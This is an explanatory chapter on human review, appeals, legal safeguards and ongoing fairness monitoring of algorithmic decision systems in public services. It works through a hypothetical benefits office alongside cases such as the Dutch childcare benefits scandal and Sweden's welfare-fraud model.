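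A pass lowers the estimated chance of serious bias only from 30% to 24%, so it should reassure hardly anyone. A fail is a strong reason to investigate. But if employers can withhold bad results, the public sees mostly passes, and the audit loses most of its value while still making the tools seem credible.

Requiring publication would therefore improve a weak audit more cheaply than most technical changes. Before the auditor starts, the benefits office could commit itself to publishing by announcing the audit, its question and the date the report is due. Claimants and journalists would then notice if the report never appeared.

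## Human review of individual decisions, and appeals

An audit can show how often a system makes mistakes, but it does little for the person a mistake affects. To protect individuals, organisations usually have a member of staff check the system's output before anyone acts on it, and let people appeal afterwards.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office review all 1,440 flagged claims before any investigation starts. Their main task is to overturn the 720 wrongful flags. If they overturn 70% of these, 216 people still face a needless investigation, compared with 576 if they overturn 20%. In both cases the office can truthfully say that a caseworker reviews every flag.

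The main reason to fear the worse figure is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own examination of the case should have led them to reject it. A caseworker might approve a flag even though payslips in the file explain the income gap, or miss an obvious mistake in a claim because the system did not flag it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell a good output from a bad one, and that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably.

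An organisation can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having an official click "approve". Letting the official override the system goes further, but people often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Policies on meaningful human involvement usually call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, yet in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

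Green thinks better training cannot fully solve this, because the task is so hard. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

He also objects that the rules let agencies promise human oversight, which makes a poor system seem safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed bad detective work. But the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had more control over its use than the detectives did.

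Green wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. He accepts that research may find better forms of oversight, so the strongest replies to him come from studies in which reviewers caught errors or improved results.

### When a person and a model do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread within a group.

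| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between tasks. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

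The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. Across 420 papers, they found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work. They also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 results are a better guide for the benefits office.

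Both analyses suggest that the office should test caseworkers alone, the model alone and the two together before deciding how to combine them. Dividing the work may be better than having a person check the model's whole decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it could not show that the division caused the improvement.

### Child-welfare staff who resisted some wrong scores

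A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how experienced staff responded to wrong scores. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. The system marks some high-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts, so some scores were too high or too low.

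De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what hotline staff did. Staff sent 66% of cases marked mandatory for investigation, compared with 57% of those that a correct score would not have marked. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They had chosen well, since investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

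The study is evidence against the claim that people follow a machine blindly. But staff went along with most of the wrong mandatory labels, perhaps partly because they needed approval to reject one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that staff could look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse.

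*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence that an algorithm can help child-protection workers. In its randomised trial (N = 4,681), workers made some decisions about whom to investigate with an algorithm's support and others without it. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm's score led them to focus on information it did not cover. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone.

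This result contradicts any general claim that human discretion adds nothing. The trial is also the kind of evidence Green proposes that agencies produce.

### People who followed biased recommendations

The Allegheny staff could find some errors by looking at one family's records. A reviewer is much less likely to notice a bias that appears only across many cases.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this at the University of Washington with 528 online participants. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other racial group, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that the researchers designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

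For high-status jobs in the experiment, participants chose a mostly White group 49% of the time without recommendations. That rose to 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the system was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its bias almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

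Since the candidates were about equally good, participants lost little by following the recommendation and could easily defend each choice. This makes the result less surprising, but it also makes the problem serious, because a reviewer who checks only whether each recommendation is reasonable can approve a discriminatory pattern without making an obvious mistake.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre gives little reason to expect professionals to be more careful than these participants, who had no real job to fill. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

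The benefits office should therefore not rely on caseworkers to correct the higher false positive rate in group B. It needs the group comparisons described earlier, and someone who can change the model or its threshold.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Many organisations count how often reviewers reject the system's output. This is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose the benefits office could have any of three teams review its 720 wrongful and 720 rightful flags:

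| Reviewers | Wrongful flags overturned | Rightful flags overturned | Override rate | People wrongly investigated | Overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 504 (70%) | 36 (5%) | 37.5% | 216 | 684 |
| Deferential | 144 (20%) | 36 (5%) | 12.5% | 576 | 684 |
| Indiscriminate | 270 (37.5%) | 270 (37.5%) | 37.5% | 450 | 450 |

The careful and indiscriminate teams have the same override rate, but the indiscriminate team's choices are no better than random. A low override rate is a bad sign here, where half the flags are wrong, but if 95% of flags were right, perfect reviewers would override only 5%.

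A target for overrides would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by rejecting flags at random. Green adds that if an agency expects to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

A better measure is the share of incorrect flags that reviewers overturn minus the share of correct flags that they overturn. The difference is 65 percentage points for the careful team, 15 for the deferential team and zero for the indiscriminate one. The office can calculate this only from cases where it already knows whether the flag was correct.

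### Testing the reviewers

The office can test reviewers by inserting known errors into their ordinary workload. It could take 100 old claims that investigators found correct, give them scores above the threshold, and mix them with real flags. It should also add 100 flagged claims with confirmed overpayments, since otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by overturning every flag. If reviewers overturn 66 of the first group and eight of the second, the overturn rates differ by 58 percentage points. With 100 claims, the 66% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 70% from 20%.

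Staff should know that such tests happen but not which claims are tests, and the office must remove the test claims before anyone writes to the claimants. Some errors should be harder to spot than others, because a test that used only small errors, or only absurd ones, could give the wrong impression of how well staff catch them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

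In a second test, reviewers judge some claims before they see the score and again afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes how to measure automation bias from such pairs by counting the correct first judgements that a wrong output overturns. Suppose reviewers see 200 wrongly flagged claims and at first recognise 150 of them as correct. If they change their minds about 45 of the 150 after seeing the score, it has overturned 30% of their correct first judgements. The office should also count how often a right score corrects a wrong first judgement, because the system may still do more good than harm.

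This test can also serve as a remedy. Green cites studies in which people used an algorithm better when they had to commit to an answer first. This step takes more staff time, so the office might require it only before suspending a payment.

A short review time is a useful warning sign. If a file takes ten minutes to read and a caseworker typically approves a flag in 40 seconds, she is not reading the file. A long review time proves less, since she may have been interrupted or spent the time looking for reasons to agree with the flag.

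The office should also break down the results by group. Suppose reviewers overturn 70% of the wrongful flags in group A but only 40% in group B. Of the 480 wrongful flags in group A and the 240 in group B, 144 would remain in each group. The false positive rate would fall from 6.7% to 2% in group A, and from 15% to 9% in group B. Review would help both groups, but a correct claimant in group B would be 4.5 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, up from 2.25 times. Such differences occur in practice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study which found that race helped to predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

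Old claims only approximate current ones, so the office should also investigate a small random sample of the real flags that its reviewers overturn. If the tests go badly, the office should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard, as the economist Walter (2023) advised when writing about the EU's then-proposed AI Act. If reviewers overturn 20% of flags, the office might raise its threshold or withdraw the model.

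### What reviewers need

Reviewers first need enough time. If each of the 1,440 flagged claims takes 20 minutes, the office needs 480 hours a year, or about 13 weeks of one person's work. If it budgets only three minutes per claim, reviewers effectively won't have time to read the files.

Disagreeing with the system should take a reviewer no more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An office that demands a written reason only for overrides makes disagreeing harder in the same way, so it should ask for a short reason either way.

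Reviewers also need information that the model lacks, such as the original documents or a phone call with the claimant. A caseworker who sees only the income gap, the number of moves and the score has no good basis for disagreeing with the model. Giving reviewers more detail about the model is a poor substitute. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults image-recognition tasks with advice from a model. Information about the model's data, design, performance and predictions made them follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong.

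Giving reviewers the authority to override a system has little effect if using it is risky for them. A caseworker who clears a flagged claim that later turns out to be overpaid may have to explain herself, while one who sends a correct claim to investigation probably will not. If managers also count cases closed per hour, agreeing with the system is safer and faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overrides not harm reviewers' careers, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

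Training and responsibility may make people somewhat less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the American military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, though, so their training may not be the reason. Green cites older research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

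In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) similarly treats government fraud examiners' over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of working under pressure. Ugale wants pilots and audits to examine how staff use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate.

### What makes an appeal work

Even the careful team would send 216 people to a needless investigation, and some could lose payments as a result. An appeal lets them supply information the reviewer didn't have, but only if four conditions are met.

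1. Notice. The claimant needs a letter that says what the office has decided, that a system contributed to it, and how and by when she can object.
2. Reasons. "Our checks selected your claim" gives her nothing to answer. "Our records show three changes of address and an income gap of 4%" lets her reply that two of the moves are the same one entered twice.
3. Correction. The office must fix the mistake in the original record, or the system may flag her again next year. It should also reconsider any earlier decision that used the wrong record.
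4. A fresh decision. Someone who did not make the first decision should examine the evidence, preferably before seeing the score, and must have the power to change the result.

What happens while a recipient waits for her appeal also matters. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) rates appeal procedures on a scale from 0 to 3. A procedure that exists only on paper gets 0, and one whose burden and costs fall on the recipient gets 1. To get 2, a procedure must be effective and suspend any sanction during the review. To get 3, it must also make the state bear the cost of its errors. A procedure that stops payments first and takes six months to hear the appeal would get at most 1, even if every case were decided correctly.

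The success rate of appeals can mislead as badly as the override rate. Suppose the office wrongly suspends payments to 100 people, of whom 20 appeal and 16 win. 84 people still have no payments, even though the 80% success rate makes the procedure appear to work. The office should treat each successful appeal as a reason to look for other claimants with the same problem. The Australian government failed to do this when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

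### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score childcare allowance applications for the risk of error and fraud. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and scored non-citizens as riskier. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but was not told why the model had picked them, and so had almost none of what a reviewer needs.

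The model was only part of the scandal. A separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients. The authority also read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of her own contribution might have to repay the entire allowance for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her own costs could owe the full €10,000.

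Parents had a legal right to object, but the authority often did not tell them what they had done wrong or which document was missing. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to 232 families in one investigation and for taking far too long to decide their objections. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

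Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, applied the same harsh all-or-nothing reading as the officials, so a parent could get an independent hearing and still lose. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised the administrative courts as well as the government. The government resigned the following month.

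Better explanations and faster decisions would have helped parents whose files contained mistakes, but not a parent who really was €200 short, because the rule itself was at fault. An appeal body therefore also needs the power to consider whether a penalty is proportionate, and a way to tell ministers or parliament when the same rule keeps producing unjust results.

### European law on automated decisions

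Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

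Green's criticism applies to the word "solely", since an organisation could add a nominal reviewer and claim to fall outside the article. European data protection regulators have said that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the article might not have protected her against either company. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of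 how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The SCHUFA judgment could matter to the benefits office if its caseworkers approve nearly every flag. A claimant whose payments stop could argue that the score effectively made the decision. Her case would be weaker if the flag led only to a request for a payslip, because that might not affect her significantly enough.

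Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Another article requires deployers to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The legal article *Better together* explains that the oversight mainly aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

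The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. But making someone aware of a bias does not remove it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An office could satisfy much of the article by training its staff and providing an override button, even if nobody used the button.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has gone further than the EU in defining what a reviewer must do. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law drops the earlier duties to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. Instead, it requires notices and gives rights to people who receive an unfavourable decision.

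It covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and essential government services. The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a "meaningful human review", for which the reviewer must:

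- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the job
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information about the system's purpose, limits and main factors.

This is close to the conditions that the research supports. The fourth condition is hard to judge from paperwork, but a deployer could show that it complies by testing reviewers on cases with known errors. The main weakness is that the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company that rejects thousands of applicants a week may say it cannot afford to review every rejection.

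| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions made solely by automated means, with serious effects | High-risk systems | Systems that materially influence important decisions |
| When a person steps in | After the decision, on request | While the system is in use | After a bad outcome, on request |
| Main gap | A reviewer with a minor but real role may take the decision outside the article | No required level of performance | Review only if commercially reasonable |
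| In application | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 for most stand-alone uses | From January 2027 |

People in Colorado cannot sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 most offenders first get 60 days to fix the violation (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). As of 9 July 2026, the attorney general was still writing the detailed rules, which could define "commercially reasonable" but might not be final until close to the law's start date.

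Elon Musk's company xAI had already challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026, arguing among other things that its rules on discrimination violated free speech. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, and on 27 April the court suspended enforcement. The new law has no rules on discrimination of this kind, so many of xAI's claims no longer apply.

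In Colorado, the new law might not cover a benefits office's model. The law covers essential government services but excludes fraud prevention. An office could say that flagging claims is fraud prevention, even though many overpayments are honest mistakes. Its claimants would then have to rely on whatever appeal rights benefits law already gives them.

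## Monitoring the system in use, and stopping it

Caseworkers and appeal bodies correct mistakes in individual claims. The benefits office also has to check whether the system as a whole still works as well as it did at launch, and be able to switch it off if it doesn't.

### Why a test result goes out of date

A model can get worse without being changed because of drift, which is a change over time in the people it is used on, in the data about them, or in how the data relate to the outcome. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured this decline in a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period.

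Some fairness measures drift more easily than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens if an outcome becomes more common in a group but the people with and without it look the same as before. If overpayments in group B rise from 20% of claims to a third, a system that flags 60% of overpaid claims and 15% of correct ones will flag 30% of the group's claims instead of 24%. The system could then fail a comparison of flag rates that it had passed before, even though the model and its error rates have not changed.

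Drift can also reduce unfairness. In Cook County, Illinois, the assessor sets the home values that determine property tax and leaves them fixed for three years. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found that this inequality shrank by nearly a fifth in the southern suburbs while the 2017 values were in force, because prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. A new machine-learning model halved the inequality in Chicago in 2021 but made no measurable difference in those suburbs in 2023. Part of the inequality there had already gone, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new values too high. An auditor who saw only one of these places could easily credit or blame the model for changes caused by the housing market.

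The way staff respond to a system also changes over time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model. Caseworkers who overturn 70% of wrongful flags in their first month may overturn a smaller share a year later.

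Vendors also update their models, and an update that helps on average can harm one group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models that predicted complications in 1.7 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. When gaps between groups had changed over time, retraining the models closed them in some cases and widened them in others.

Finally, as in the north-and-south example, the system's decisions shape the data for the next model. If the office retrains the model on all its claims, the 480 overpayments that the system missed enter the data as examples of claims to leave alone.

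### What to record and who responds

Ferrara distinguishes between monitoring that compares predictions with known outcomes and monitoring that works without known outcomes. The office needs both because it knows each month how many claims the system flagged but may wait half a year for the investigation results.

For each claim, the office should record the facts as they stood on the day of scoring, the score, the threshold and the version of the model. It should add the caseworker's decision and the result of any investigation or appeal. It can store ethnicity and other protected characteristics separately, where only the people who calculate group rates can see them.

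| Tracked for each group | How often | Who gets the alarm | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual values in each input | Daily | Developers | Stop scoring until they have repaired the data |
| Share of claims flagged | Monthly | Developers and the benefits manager | Explain the change in writing within ten working days |
| Share of flags that caseworkers overturn | Monthly | Head of casework | Retest reviewers with known errors |
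| Successful appeals, by cause | Monthly | Head of appeals | Look for other claimants with the same problem |
| Precision | Quarterly | Internal reviewers | Compare with the figure at launch |
| False positive rate and detection rate | Every six months | The person who approved the release | Suspend the system if a rate is beyond its limit |

Everyone who gets an alarm also needs the authority to do what the last column requires.

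Ready-made software covers only part of this plan. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two popular open-source fairness toolkits evaluate a model at a single point in time. A widely used checklist for running machine-learning systems has seven monitoring tests, none of them about fairness. Amazon sells a tool that recalculates bias measures at regular intervals and sends an alert when one falls outside its permitted range.

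The law does not fill the gap. New York requires an audit every year, regardless of what happens in between. The EU's AI Act requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life but, as Liu points out, does not specify what result should trigger a review. The Act also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but some faults take longer than that to discover.

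### A control chart for group B

A control chart shows whether a count has moved further from its usual level than chance would explain. Group B makes about 167 claims a month, and the system normally flags 24% of them, or 40. The typical chance variation, one standard deviation, is:

√(167 × 0.24 × 0.76) = 5.5

A common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the usual level. Here that limit is 56.6, so the alarm sounds at 57 flags. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set it off about once in 40 years.

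If group B's flag rate rises to 30%, the office should expect 50 flags a month, which is still below the limit. Each month has about a 14% chance of an alarm, so detection takes about seven months on average, and there is a 16% chance of no alarm in a full year. In seven months, the system would flag about 70 more people in group B than at the old rate.

The office can detect the change sooner by lowering the limit or by pooling several months:

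| Rule | Alarm sounds at | Average time to detect a rise to 30% | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, three standard deviations | 57 of 167 | 7.1 months | One in 40 years |
| One month, two standard deviations | 52 of 167 | 2.5 months | One in 4 years |
| Three months pooled, three standard deviations | 149 of 500 | 5.4 months | One in 140 years |

One false alarm in four years seems tolerable for a single rate. But if the office tracked 20 independent rates with the lower limit, it would get at least one false alarm in about a third of months, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

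Pooling reduces false alarms but delays the response to a sudden fault, so the office could run both a monthly and a pooled chart. If a bad update raised the flag rate to 40%, the monthly chart would have about a 95% chance of detecting it in the first month, while the pooled chart could not signal a problem until the quarter ended.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each month, the office adds the number of flags above 45 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer, but never lets the total fall below zero. The figure of 45 is halfway between the expected 40 flags and the 50 the office wants to detect. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 15. Monthly counts of 48, 52, 49 and 51 give totals of 3, 10, 14 and 20, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month, although no month came near 57. This chart would detect a rise to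 30% in three to four months on average, with false alarms almost as rare as under the three-standard-deviation rule.

All these charts detect change, so they treat the starting level as normal. Group B's flag rate was already twice group A's when monitoring began, and a chart of group B alone would never signal that gap, so the office also needs fixed limits.

The office also can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. Group B's flag rate could reach 30% because a third of the group's claims now contain an overpayment, which would raise precision to 67%, or because the false positive rate has gone up from 15% to 22.5%, which would lower precision to 40%. The office should wait for enough finished investigations to tell which explanation is right before it retrains anything, but it can stop suspending payments in the meantime.

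### Checking claims that the system did not flag

The random sample of unflagged claims that the office used to estimate its detection rate also goes out of date. Suppose people start earning money through a delivery app that doesn't report to the tax office. The training data has no overpayments of this kind, so the model flags none of them. The flag rate stays the same, precision looks normal, and the retrained model will learn that such claims are correct.

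Only a new sample of unflagged claims would reveal these cases. The sample must be random, because caseworkers who picked odd-looking claims would find too many overpayments of the kinds they already knew about. Group B has 1,520 unflagged claims a year. If the office checks 200 of them and finds 21 overpayments, it can estimate that the system missed about 160 in the whole group, which gives a detection rate of 60%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

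These checks put a burden on people whom nobody suspects. The office can reduce it by looking first at records it already holds, contacting claimants only if something is unclear, and never suspending a payment during a random check. It should also use the results to train the next model, since they are the only data that the current model did not help select.

Checking a random sample of cases can reveal whether a model treats groups unequally, as it did in Sweden. In 2017 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency investigated 6,129 parents who had claimed an allowance for looking after sick children. A learned model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* compared the two sets. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely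 to select a woman. It was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with university degrees and people with above-median incomes. The agency had refused to release these data, and the journalists got them from a government inspectorate that had used them for a 2018 report.

### Faults between the parts of a system

Monitoring each part of a decision system separately can miss a fault in how the parts fit together. Suppose the tax office starts sending income figures from before pension contributions are deducted, instead of after, and this adds five percentage points to everyone's income gap. A claimant who has moved three times and reported her income correctly used to score 0.23. She now scores 0.28, above the 0.25 threshold, and the system flags her. The tax office's figures are correct by its own definition, and the model does the same calculation as before.

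Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine connections within and around AI systems, and found 58. They identify three kinds of connection to examine: between the components of one system, between a system and the people and procedures around it, and between two or more AI systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying one. Most measured technical performance, while only about a tenth checked whether the connected parts were compatible. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and many did not make clear who was responsible for the result.

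The benefits office could make one person responsible for each connection. That person would agree with the supplier on what each field means, test the connection after any change, and use the contract to require notice of changes.

### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) followed candidates through an entire system of this kind. It audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that uses search software from the vendor TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

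| Stage | What happens | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any check for requirements that exclude people unfairly |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | Any comparison between analysts |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | The terms |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its candidates | How it matches and ranks them, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
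| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | The reasons |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Most of what happened to the candidates |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. The shortlists were less equal:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
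|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also did badly compared with men of the same age, with a ratio of 0.77. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women paid less than those matched to men. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

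The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved. The auditors could not establish why, and the agency had recorded no deliberate change to the system. An auditor who visited only in 2017 or only in 2022 would have given a misleading account of the other year.

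These results do not show that anyone discriminated. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so women and men at the same stage may have differed in ways that mattered to the job. Sex was missing from 24% of records. The agency does not systematically collect results after the shortlist, which weakens even the reassuring figure for hires. Because TalentClue disclosed neither its matching method nor any fairness tests, Galdón-Clavell could not separate the software's effect from the effects of the analysts or the candidate pool.

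The audit recommends continuous monitoring, with support from independent evaluators. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, so she has an interest in that advice. But the missing records are a problem no matter who does the monitoring, and the agency could start keeping its analysts' search terms without hiring anyone.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An office that waits for a crisis before discussing whether to suspend its system will have that discussion under pressure from people who depend on it. Researchers have not settled what the limits should be. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness should pause a medical tool among the questions still to answer. The benefits office could nevertheless adopt rules like these:

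1. Stop the same day if a fault suspends payments without a caseworker's approval, or if a data source fails.
2. Stop if any group's false positive rate is above the 10% limit that the office set for release.
3. Stop if nobody has explained an alarm within 30 days.
4. Stop if the vendor changes the model without notice, until the office has repeated its tests.

The office can also take smaller steps than stopping the system. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments automatically when its fraud detector flagged a case. After complaints from claimants and politicians, it ended the automatic suspensions but kept the detector, Big Issue reported.

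Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This rule sets no threshold for how many wrongful flags are too many.

Limits can also be too loose to catch anything. Lighthouse Reports obtained a fairness procedure that the Swedish agency designed after the 2018 criticism. A group failed the first test only if its share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. The model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first test, and they passed the second, so the model would have stayed in use. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the procedure.

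### How Sweden's model was switched off

The agency introduced the system in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In 2018 the inspectorate found that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the analysis. The model stayed in use even after a data protection officer who had worked at the agency warned in 2020 that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people.

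Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their findings in November 2024. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the grounds. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. On 18 November IMY closed the case because there was no longer anything to inspect (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

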